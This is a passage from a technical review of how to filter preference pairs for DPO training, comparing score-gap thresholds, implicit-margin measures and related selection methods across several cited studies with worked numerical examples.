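A minimum score for the chosen answer removes pairs such as D–E, in which the policy would learn to imitate the better of two poor answers. A minimum score for the rejected answer and a maximum gap both exclude answers so bad that the policy has little to learn from them.

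A percentile cut keeps a fixed share of the pairs, say the 30% with the widest gaps. It works on any scorer's scale, but it keeps 30% even if the scorer can't distinguish between any of the answers. Applied within each prompt, it keeps pairs from every prompt, including prompts whose answers are all about equally good, which a minimum gap would drop. Pairing only the best answer with the worst is an extreme case of this per-prompt cut.

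These rules leave the loss unchanged. A margin inside the loss, such as the offset described earlier, keeps every pair but changes how far the policy has to separate the two answers.

### One threshold on one metric

The Slovene project has the simplest rule, which keeps a pair if its CometKiwi scores differ by more than 0.05. Vajda and colleagues translated each article with both GaMS-9B-Instruct and EuroLLM-9B-Instruct. Of the final 35,000 pairs, about 8,800 came from checks for language and completeness, about 7,000 from the artificial headings, and about 19,000 from CometKiwi. If nearly all the other articles were scored with CometKiwi, the threshold kept a little over a fifth of their pairs.

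In the normal-error model, a filter this strict leaves about 95% of the labels correct if error makes up half of the score variance, and about 80% if it makes up four-fifths. Generating and scoring the translations took about 12 GPU-hours and the final training run took 112, so the discarded pairs took little compute compared with training.

On both Wikipedia and news articles, the trained policy had a higher COMET score than either model that supplied the translations. But the team didn't train with any threshold other than 0.05, and 45% of the pairs didn't depend on it, so the result doesn't show whether it was a good choice.

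Validation loss isn't enough to choose the minimum gap either. Vajda and colleagues used it to choose β and the learning rate, and it is a reasonable guide for those as long as the validation pairs stay the same. But raising the minimum gap for the validation pairs too leaves pairs that are easier to order, so the loss can fall even if the translations don't improve.

They also suggest training on the obvious errors first and then on pairs with progressively smaller score gaps. This would keep more of the data, but the labels on the close pairs would be as unreliable as before.

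### Two scorers, with floors and a ceiling

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate filter to improve Tango, a model that generates sound from captions. For each of 14,000 captions, they generated four clips with different numbers of denoising steps, from 5 to 100, and four more with 50 steps. Within each set of four, they took the clip with the highest CLAP score and paired it with each of the other three. They also generated rejected clips from the altered captions described earlier, in which GPT-4 had changed the content or the order of events.

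Each pair then had to meet every condition on two versions of CLAP:

| Condition | First CLAP model | Second CLAP model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen clip's score | at least 0.45 | at least 0.60 |
| Rejected clip's score | at least 0.40 | at least 0 |
| Score gap | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

The minimum score for the chosen clip is redundant on the first model, because a rejected clip at 0.40 or above and a gap of at least 0.05 already put the chosen clip at 0.45 or above. Requiring both models to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not biases they share.

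The filter left 15,025 pairs, with an average gap of 0.19. Of these, 5,729 came from repeated generation with the original captions. If all 14,000 captions supplied three pairs in both settings, there were 84,000 pairs before filtering, and those 5,729 are about 7% of them.

The other 9,296 pairs came from altered captions. Their labels don't depend on CLAP, but the filter keeps a pair only if CLAP also scores the rejected clip lower. The filter therefore removes many of the pairs that could have taught the policy something CLAP measures poorly, such as the order of events.

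Majumder and colleagues tried several values for two of the thresholds on the second CLAP model. They adopted a minimum gap of 0.08 and a floor of 0.60 for the chosen clip, which gave the best results on automatic measures. Listeners didn't rate the alternatives.

The trained model's CLAP score also varied with the source of the rejected clips. It was 0.54 without the altered captions (the same as Tango's before training), 0.56 without the repeated generations, and 0.57 with both. These datasets also differ in size, so part of the difference may come from the number of pairs.

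For 50 captions, at least four listeners rated each clip from 1 to 5. Average sound quality rose from 3.81 for Tango to 3.99 for Tango 2, and average relevance to the caption rose from 3.77 to 4.07. These ratings are better evidence than a CLAP score, but they reflect the whole procedure, including one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen clips. One automatic measure, the distance between generated and real recordings, got slightly worse.

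### A minimum gap that depends on the better answer

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to convert scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, into structured text. They used DPO mainly to stop loops, in which a model repeats a word or phrase until it reaches the output limit. For 23,726 pages, they collected transcriptions from four fine-tuned models and added the reference transcription. A large vision-language model graded each transcription from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, precision, formatting and structure, and the score was the average of the four grades.

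The minimum gap depends on the higher score in the pair:

| Higher score | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 900 or more | 200 |
| 800 to 899 | 400 |
| Below 800 | pair discarded |

If both transcriptions are poor, neither is a good target, so the team discarded pairs in which both scored below 800. They accepted a mediocre chosen transcription only if the rejected one was far worse. Of 237,260 candidate pairs, 49,170 (21%) remained.

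The rule changes abruptly at a score of 900. A transcription scoring 900 can be paired with one scoring 700, but a transcription scoring 899 needs a rejected partner at 499 or below. The judge is probably not accurate to a single point, so pairs near the boundary are kept or dropped by chance.

Averaging the four grades also affects which errors remain in the training pairs. Suppose a transcription has perfect text but gets 0 for structure because its format is broken. Its average is 750, so pairing it with a flawless transcription gives a gap of 250, and the filter keeps the pair. A transcription with a few misread names might lose 100 points on precision and none elsewhere. The gap is then only 25, and the filter drops the pair. As a result, the policy trains on gross failures more often than on ordinary reading errors.

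The results fit this. Cardoso and colleagues compared five models before and after DPO on a benchmark of 496 pages. The total number of transcriptions that ended in a loop fell from 117 to about 35. Most of that drop came from the weakest model, which went from 80 to 20. The two models they released had few loops to begin with, and went from 5 to 2 and from 8 to 1, measured before compression. Accuracy hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved by 0.014 or less for four of the models and fell by 0.026 for the fifth.

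The thresholds may not explain the improvement, because the team also deliberately kept loops as rejected answers wherever possible. They tested how sensitive the results were to the thresholds but published no figures.

Unlike the Tango 2 team, they set no ceiling on the gap. A transcription stuck in a loop gets a very low score, so a ceiling would have removed many examples of the failure they wanted to correct. A ceiling suits Tango 2 because a clip unrelated to its caption shows little about the mistakes that matter.

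### Five minimum gaps compared

Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five different minimum gaps in their re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization. GPT-4o rated answers from 0 to 6, and a chosen answer needed at least 5. GPT-4o also judged the trained models' answers against its own, so the win rates aren't comparable with the AlpacaEval results in earlier sections.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
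|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

Before training, the length-controlled win rate was 31.7%. All five runs improved on it, and the smallest dataset did about as well as one 82 times its size.

The sweep doesn't identify a best value. Each plain win rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points. Five independent estimates with errors of that size would spread over about 4 points by chance, and the observed spread is 2.6 points for the plain rate and 2.4 for the length-controlled one. All the runs answered the same 805 prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than one between independent estimates. But each setting had only one training run, so nobody knows how much a repeat would differ.

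The sweep also doesn't show that the minimum gap is unimportant, because raising it reduced the amount of training. Each update used 32 pairs, so a minimum gap of 1 allowed about 4,600 updates over the three rounds, and a minimum gap of 5 allowed about 57. The learning rate took 100 updates to reach its full value, so it never did in the run with the fewest pairs. The runs with large minimum gaps may have been helped by more accurate labels but hurt by having too few updates.

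The 6-point rise in win rate is surprising after so little training. Either a few dozen small updates are enough for most of the gain, or part of the difference from the starting model has another cause. Training on 1,815 random pairs from the largest dataset would have helped separate the effect of label accuracy from the effect of the number of pairs.

Implementation details affected the results more than varying the minimum gap across all five settings did. Tsai and colleagues ran these settings with separate scripts and at most 2,000 updates per round. The run with a minimum gap of 2 reached 37.7%. With the same gap, their main run reached 45.3% and the reference run for their other experiments reached 43.9%.

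Another of their experiments also suggests a small dataset can be enough. They kept the minimum gap at 2 and varied the number of answers sampled per prompt. One sample gave 6,733 pairs and a win rate of 44.9%, while seven gave 68,819 pairs and a win rate of 44.2%. These were single runs too. The team published the work in November 2026, but ran all the experiments in the second half of 2024 with the models of that time.

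### Filtering compared with no filtering

The sweep has no unfiltered run. Ratings are whole numbers, so a minimum gap of 1 removes only ties, but requiring the chosen answer to score at least 5 also removes every pair in which both answers score below 5.

Direct Nash Optimization (2024) compared filtered with unfiltered data, using ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. One model trained for a single pass on all 63,000 pairs, and another on the 42,000 pairs whose ratings differed by at least 1 point out of 10. The plain AlpacaEval win rate was 9.6% without the filter and 11.6% with it, even though the filtered run had a third fewer updates. This is modest evidence for filtering, because with 805 prompts a difference of 2 percentage points is only slightly larger than its standard error if the two evaluations are independent.

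But in the soft-target experiments described earlier, which also used UltraFeedback, DPO on Gemma-7B did better with all pairs than with any of the three minimum gaps tried. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and neither difference in performance is large enough to settle whether a minimum gap helps.

A third comparison filters UltraFeedback without using its ratings. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, set a threshold on the reference model's probabilities:

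| log π₀(chosen) / length − log π₀(rejected) / length | ≥ δ,

where length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer. The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a pair passes whichever answer the reference model finds more likely. With δ = 1, the average token in one answer must be about 2.7 times as probable as in the other, as a geometric mean. Pairs that pass a higher threshold also tend to have wider gaps in their GPT-4 ratings, so the filter can stand in for a score gap when no scores exist.

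The MT-Bench results, with the share of pairs kept in brackets, were:

| Model | All pairs | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 (70%) | 6.97 (48%) | 6.99 (21%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.40 | not reported | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.74 | not reported | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

No threshold was best for all three models, and only the gains for Llama-3-8B were large. Mistral did as well when trained on a fifth of the data as on all of it. As in the sweep by Tsai and colleagues, a random subset of the same size would have shown whether the selection mattered or the dataset was larger than necessary.

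The method may also depend on where the answers came from. UltraFeedback's answers come from many different models, and a large probability gap can mean one answer is in an unfamiliar style. Answers sampled from a single policy at the same temperature probably have more similar average probabilities, so the same δ would leave far fewer pairs.

### How the filter changes the mix of data

A higher minimum gap changes the kind of pairs in the dataset as well as their number. Tsai and colleagues counted whether the chosen and rejected answers came from the model in training or from the teacher, GPT-4o:

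| Minimum gap | Teacher beats model | Model beats teacher | Both from model | Average rating of rejected answers | Trained model's average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 17% | 53% | 3.7 | 2,978 characters |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 46% | 3.4 | 2,931 |
| 3 | 38% | 27% | 35% | 2.0 | 2,619 |
| 4 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 1.4 | 2,551 |
| 5 | 35% | 51% | 14% | 0.9 | 2,542 |

The average rating of the chosen answers stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so nearly all the widening came from worse rejected answers. On the rubric, an answer gets 4 points if it deals correctly with nearly everything the user asked, and 1 point if it only has the form of an answer. With a minimum gap of 1, the policy mostly learns to tell excellent answers from decent ones. Raising the minimum to 5 trains it to tell excellent answers from useless ones, which is easier and probably less necessary.

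The sources of the answers changed too. Pairs in which the model wrote both answers fell from about half of the data to a seventh. With a minimum gap of 5, the largest group was 923 pairs in which the model's answer beat the teacher's. The teacher, GPT-4o, seldom writes an answer that deserves 0 or 1 out of 6, so some of these low ratings may be mistakes. Tsai and colleagues found replies in which GPT-4o had mixed up the numbering of the answers, and discarded those they caught. One such mistake can produce several pairs, because a teacher answer wrongly given a low rating can lose to all five of the model's answers.

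Prompts drop out unevenly as well. Each prompt needs at least one good answer and one that is much worse, so a minimum gap removes prompts that the policy always answers well, and a floor on the chosen score removes those it always answers badly. Prompts with a mix of good and bad answers may each contribute many pairs. If every good answer is paired with every bad one, a prompt with three of each gives nine pairs, while a prompt with one good answer and five bad ones gives five. Tsai and colleagues started with 63,967 prompts. With a minimum gap of 5, at most 3% of them could have contributed a pair.

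A minimum gap can shift the subject matter of a dataset if some topics produce more varied answers than others. The Slovene dataset shows little sign of such a shift between its two sources. The number of pairs remaining was about 37% of the number of articles for Wikipedia and 33% for news, although these figures include the pairs from other checks.

The trained model's answers were also shorter at higher minimum gaps. Tsai and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the teacher's answers, which are typically shorter, make up more of the chosen answers at minimum gaps of 3 to 5. But the teacher's share doesn't closely match the changes in length. A simpler explanation is that runs with higher minimum gaps had fewer updates. Every run made answers longer than the starting model's average of 2,237 characters, and runs with fewer updates had less opportunity to lengthen them.

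### Setting the value with human labels

A few hundred human comparisons are enough to replace a guess with a rough estimate. The following procedure combines the measurements from earlier sections:

1. Fix the scorer, its software version, the number of samples and the pairing rule. Changing any of them changes what a given gap means.
2. Remove gross failures, such as answers in the wrong language, with separate checks.
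3. Score the candidates and divide the pairs into about five bands by score gap. Draw 80 pairs from each band, with no prompt appearing twice. A plain random sample would contain too few wide gaps.
4. Have three people compare the two answers in each pair, in random order and without seeing the scores. Take the majority verdict and count a tie as half an agreement.
5. For each band, calculate how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer.
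6. For each possible minimum gap, add up the pairs that would remain and estimate the share with correct labels.

At a minute per comparison, this takes 20 hours of work. We estimated earlier that translation raters are right roughly 77% of the time. If each person here is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 87% of the time.

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 candidate pairs and gets these results:

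| Score gap | Pairs | People agree with the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 3,500 | 52% |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 2,200 | 72% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 900 | 82% |
| Above 0.15 | 400 | 78% |

The measure used earlier, in which N pairs with a share ε of wrong labels are worth N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones, then allows a comparison of thresholds:

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Share correct | Worth in clean pairs |
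|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 63% | 629 |
| 0.02 | 6,500 | 68% | 863 |
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 75% | 893 |
| 0.10 | 1,300 | 81% | 492 |
| 0.15 | 400 | 78% | 125 |

The two best minimum gaps are 0.02 and 0.05, but the sample is too small to show which gives more value, because each band's agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A minimum gap of 0.05 is the better choice here because it gives about the same value with roughly half the training. Keeping every pair and weighting it by its band's accuracy would be equivalent to having 1,046 clean pairs, but would require training on all 10,000.

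Errors in the human majority verdict don't change which threshold comes out best if the verdict is equally reliable in every band, because they shrink the estimated value of every threshold by the same factor. In practice, people are less reliable on close pairs, which makes the scorer look worse there than it is and pushes the estimated threshold too high.

The same comparisons can reveal problems that no threshold will fix. The developer should calculate agreement separately for pairs in which the higher-scoring answer is longer, for pairs in which it is shorter, and for each source of answers. If people agree with the scorer 80% of the time when it favours the shorter answer and 55% when it favours the longer one, the scorer has a length bias, and raising the minimum gap may only increase the share of pairs that reflect it. Reading some of the pairs with the widest gaps can also help,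 especially if agreement stops rising there, as it does in this example.

The estimate covers label accuracy and the number of pairs but not how much the policy can learn from each pair, so the last step is to test it by training. A useful test compares the estimated minimum gap with a lower one, with no minimum gap, and with a random subset of pairs the same size as the filtered dataset. All the runs should have the same number of updates, and each setting needs at least two or three runs to show how much the results vary by chance. People should then compare the trained models' answers, because the scorer that selected the pairs isn't an independent measure of answer quality.

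## When a large score gap does not make a useful pair

A pair helps training if its label is right and the policy still has something to learn from it. The score gap is mainly evidence about whether the label is right. How much is left to learn depends on the policy and is usually measured by the implicit margin. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a reward model's score gaps and the implicit margins of a small trained model, so filtering on one is a poor substitute for filtering on the other.

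### What the gradient weight shows

A pair's weight in the DPO gradient, σ(−m), depends on the implicit margin m and not on the score gap. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.1 when m reaches 2.2 and to 0.01 when m reaches 4.6, so once the policy separates a pair by a wide margin, further training on that pair barely changes the policy.

The value of β determines how soon a pair stops having much effect on training. If the preferred answer's log-ratio is 10 higher than the other's, the pair's weight is 0.27 with β = 0.1 and 0.007 with β = 0.5. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe β as a hidden filter on pairs that the policy already separates. A larger β also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels, which they consider the most harmful pairs. They cite results from an earlier method, β-DPO. Raising β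 from 0.1 to 0.5 in that work increased the win rate from 7% to 31% on pairs with a wide gap, but lowered it from 43% to 33% on pairs with a narrow gap.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, object to selecting pairs by score gap alone, because a clear gap is worth little if the policy already has the preference. They refresh the reference model often, which keeps every weight near 0.5, and rank pairs by

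log π(rejected) − log π(chosen).

A high value means that the current policy is more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. The measure needs no reference model. Combined with a scheme for choosing which prompts to sample answers for, it matched the results of training on all pairs and used about a third of the compute.

The mathematical argument for this measure is weaker. It relies on the claim that a larger value guarantees a larger gradient, but the gradient depends on how fast the log-probabilities change with the parameters, not on how large they are. The measure also favours pairs with a long chosen answer, since every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability.

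### Alignment potential

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the score gap and the implicit margin in one number. In the exact solution behind DPO, the best policy's implicit margin equals the difference in reward between the two answers, so the amount left to learn is the score gap minus the current implicit margin.

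This simple version fails when the scorer is wrong. In one of their examples, a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one. The language model favoured the correct answer, with an implicit margin of −5.5. The difference is 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a mislabelled pair ranks among the most valuable. Huang and colleagues' remedy is to subtract sizes instead:

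alignment potential = |score gap| − |implicit margin|.

The pair now gets 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. As a wider check on the remedy, GPT-4 compared the answers again in the top 10% of pairs under each version. It agreed with the reward model's labels clearly more often on the pairs with high alignment potential.

The drawback of using absolute values is that a margin of +5.5 would also give 0.7, so the measure ranks a pair equally low whether the policy strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the scorer. When they disagree and the scorer is right, that pair is the most useful kind for training the policy. Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the pairs furthest from the optimum converges more than twice as fast as training on random pairs. But the proof assumes true rewards, and under that assumption the pair rated 11.7 would be the best one to train on.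 The theorem therefore supports the simple version, and the absolute values are a practical guard against scoring errors, which the theorem does not cover.

Alignment potential is also harder to use before training, when every implicit margin is zero and the potential is just the score gap. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the implicit margin with the one used in SimPO, β times the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. This measures which answer is already more likely per token under the starting model, not how training has changed the model. The filter of Diwan and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same quantity in the opposite way, keeping pairs in which it is large. Their pairs came mostly from many different models, while Huang and colleagues' answers came from the policy itself, which may explain why both teams saw improvements.

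In the main selection experiment, the team used SimPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential, about 24,000 pairs. The length-controlled win rate was 2.5 points higher than with a random 40% for one model and 6.2 points higher for the other. Selecting only by score gap or only by the smallest log-probability difference also beat random selection, but by less. The methods ranked in the same order when the team used another reward model, and when they trained Gemma with DPO.

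A second experiment gives less clear support. The team trained each model on 10,000 pairs, then added 10,000 more. These were either unselected pairs with new UltraFeedback prompts, or pairs selected from a pool whose prompts the model had rewritten. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Added pairs | Llama, DPO | Gemma, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 54.0% | 28.5% | 56.9% |
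| Unselected | 42.7% | 62.6% | 35.8% | 66.4% |
| Widest score gaps | 40.0% | 63.3% | 41.1% | 66.8% |
| Highest alignment potential | 42.8% | 63.9% | 43.8% | 66.9% |

Alignment potential is best in every column, but its gain over unselected pairs is large only for Llama with SimPO. With DPO, the gains were 0.2 and 1.3 points. Adding more pairs of any kind mattered far more than how the team selected them.

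The measure also depends on β, which sets the relative weight of the two margins. With a very small β, the measure ranks pairs by score gap alone, and with a very large β, only the log-probabilities count. A reward model's units are arbitrary, so developers have to tune β for each scorer.

### The implicit margin as a second opinion

Deng and colleagues prefer pairs with a large implicit margin. Their aim is to counteract the shrinkage that noisy labels cause, and they want evidence from two sources that a label is right. The method has three steps:

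1. Train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.
2. For every pair, compute the score gap from a reward model and the implicit margin from the small model.
3. Convert each margin to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, cutting off extreme values, and combine the two.

If the two probabilities are p and q, the combined one is

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

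Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.79, and 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.5. A pair that is low on either measure therefore ranks lower. The formula treats the two sources as independent given the true preference, which is doubtful if, for example, both favour long answers.

The team first tested several ways of choosing 2,000 pairs, training Llama-3.2-3B on each set. GPT-4 judged the results. The table shows win rates for summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback:

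| Training pairs | Reddit | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Widest score gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

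Selecting pairs by each margin alone did worse than random selection on one of the three datasets, while combining the margins was best or close to best on all three. Training on pairs with the most negative implicit margins did serious harm on every dataset. The training loss on these pairs fell about as fast as on pairs with the largest positive margins, so a rapidly falling loss does not indicate good data.

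For larger models, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, 10% of UltraFeedback or of a version with answers from the policy, and report win-rate gains of 3 to 8 points over training on the full dataset. That range fits their seven comparisons only if one takes the larger of the gains in plain and length-controlled win rate for each. The length-controlled gain was 8.0 points for Mistral-7B, 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B, between 1.4 and 4.1 in the four comparisons with Llama-3-8B, and 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B. Even the smallest gain is useful, because it came with a tenth of the training data.

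The implicit margin contributed most when the answers came from other models. On the original UltraFeedback, selecting pairs by implicit margin alone gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 29.7%, compared with 26.3% for the score gap alone and 30.0% for both. On answers sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, the score gap did better than the implicit margin, with 35.1% against 33.7%, and using both gave 36.4%.

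Selection also helped when the policy generated new pairs in each of three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the final length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.5% to 48.5% and made its answers slightly shorter.

### Hard pairs, sought and avoided

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. Their reason is that the gradient weight is larger for pairs a model can barely separate than for pairs it separates easily.

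The argument covers only margins of zero or more. The weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that pairs with negative margins are undesirable because the preference may be reversed. But they rank pairs by the signed margin, so the pairs with the most negative margins come first. If the selecting model's scores contradicted more than 10% of the labels, they would contradict the label of every selected pair.

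Even so, their selection did slightly better than random in DPO training on all four datasets they tried. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Tulu 3, with these length-controlled win rates:

| Dataset | Random 10% | Smallest margins, 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

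The gains over random selection are only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Selection and training on Skywork took 83 minutes, including the time to compute margins, compared with 126 minutes for the full dataset.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that hard pairs do harm. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half. They averaged the results over three random splits. A high loss means the model learned from similar pairs but still didn't predict this label. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs, so the measure reflects a stable property of the pairs.

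Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% for Mistral-7B and 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. DPO on the full dataset scored 15.1% and 18.2%, but Gao and colleagues took these figures from an earlier paper. In their own runs, with a reward model as the judge, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average across four models. Showing the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them from easy to hard, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. Gao and colleagues note that their method tends to favour longer answers, which may explain part of the gain in the plain win rate.

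They attribute the harm to limited model capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Wrong labels could also explain the harm, so they tried reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not prevent the decline. However, if half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave half wrong, so the test rules out only the case in which most were wrong. Reversing only the labels that a reward model disagreed with added less than 1 point, which is better evidence for their view.

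Deng and colleagues' loss curves are evidence against the capacity explanation. Their models quickly learned the pairs with the most negative margins when trained only on those pairs. Such pairs may be hard because they conflict with the rest of the dataset, with labels that are wrong or follow an unusual preference.

### Which model supplied the margin

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from using one term for different measurements:

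| Work | Model that supplies the margin | Stage | Preferred pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The policy, using log-probability per token | Before training | Wide score gap, small log-probability difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | The policy, without the reference model | During training | Rejected answer likelier than the chosen one |
| Deng and colleagues | A separate small model | After DPO on 2,000 pairs | Wide score gap and large positive margin |
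| Gao and colleagues | Copies of the starting model | After DPO on the other half of the data | Low loss, meaning a large positive margin |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate, already aligned model | After its own preference training | Smallest margin, including negative ones |

When the current policy gives a pair a large margin, it has already learned that preference. If a separate model that was not trained on the pair gives it a large margin, the label can be predicted from other data, which is evidence that the label is right. The policy may not have learned the preference yet, so it is consistent to prefer pairs with a small margin in the policy and a large margin in a separate model.

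Qi and colleagues' results remain a problem, because they also used a separate model but preferred small margins. On UltraFeedback, their lowest 10% of pairs did slightly better than random ones, while Deng and colleagues' 2,000 most negative pairs, about 3% of the dataset, did far worse. The harm may be concentrated at the very bottom of the ranking. Another of Qi and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When they trained reward models on the SHP pairs with the smallest margins, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 62.8% with the lowest 5% of pairs and 70.6% with the lowest 10%. Too little data is unlikely to explain the lower score, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,000 random UltraFeedback pairs were enough to reach 70.2%.

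"Difficulty" sometimes refers to the score gap instead. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues studied this gap using an oracle, a reward model treated as the true measure of quality. Pairs with wide gaps gave better results than pairs with narrow ones, especially for small models, and the widest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. If the oracle also sets the labels, none of them are wrong, so cleaner labels can't be the only benefit of a wide gap. A large difference in quality may also be easier to learn from. The score gap is therefore some indication of a pair's learning value, though it can't show what a particular policy already knows.

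A pair's usefulness depends partly on the policy being trained, so a ranking made for one model may suit another less well. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a ranking made with a 3-billion-parameter model, but slightly less than from its own. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also argues for adapting selection to the model, and combines two model-dependent scores so that their errors partly offset each other.

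### Answers that differ in more than quality

Even with a correct label and an untrained policy, a pair can teach the wrong thing. If the chosen answer is more accurate but also longer and full of emojis, DPO raises the probability of all three features. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that divides the difference in quality by the total difference between the answers. The distance-calibrated reward margin is

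DCRM = (σ(score gap) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here e is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means that one answer scores clearly higher than the other, although the two are otherwise similar.

They trained three small models on answers to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, varying where the answers came from. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which started with a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%, the results were:

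| Source of the two answers | Label | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | Reward model | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral-7B | Reward model | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 20.0% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Gemma always chosen | 10.3% |

Always choosing the stronger model's answer left the policy worse than before training. The reward model scored the Mistral answer higher in about 30% of these pairs, and the policy could lower its loss by copying Gemma's style instead of improving its answers.

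Across datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Huang and Goyal then used it to choose the best of all possible pairs of existing answers. Training on these pairs instead of the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring answers raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 22.36% to 22.41% for Llama-2-7B. The selected pairs had slightly narrower score gaps, and the answers within them were much more alike.

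For Llama-2-7B, removing the score gap from the pair-selection formula lowered the win rate to 14.8%, because the method then chose nearly identical answers. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0%, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 16.1% to 14.6%. The case for penalising differences in general is therefore stronger than the case for this formula.

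To see what models learned from the pairs, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Even when both answers came from the policy, only 42% to 43% of the differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness or accuracy. The trained model's answers differed from the original model's in a similar mix of ways.

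### A pair with a gibberish answer

Suppose a good translation of 25 tokens scores 0.86 and can be paired with either of two rejected answers. One is a flawed translation that differs in three tokens and scores 0.71. The other is 25 tokens of random characters and scores 0.10. The policy's average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the good translation, −0.6 for the flawed one and −8 for the random characters.

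| Measure | Flawed translation | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Gradient weight at the first step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alignment potential, per-token version with β = 1 | 0.05 | −6.74 |
| log π(rejected) − log π(chosen) | −2.5 | −187.5 |
| DCRM | 0.0058 | 0.0008 |

The label on the gibberish pair is almost certainly right, and a minimum score gap would keep the pair. The first gradient weight doesn't reveal the problem either, because the implicit margin measures change since the start of training, not how unlikely the gibberish already was. All three measures that use the policy's probabilities rank the pair with the flawed translation higher.

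Training soon separates the gibberish pair. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight falls to 0.01 once the two log-ratios differ by 46. The policy can reach that difference by making each gibberish token about one-sixth as likely, which has almost no effect on its translations because it would never have written those tokens. Rejecting the worst of several hundred samples causes a milder form of the same problem.

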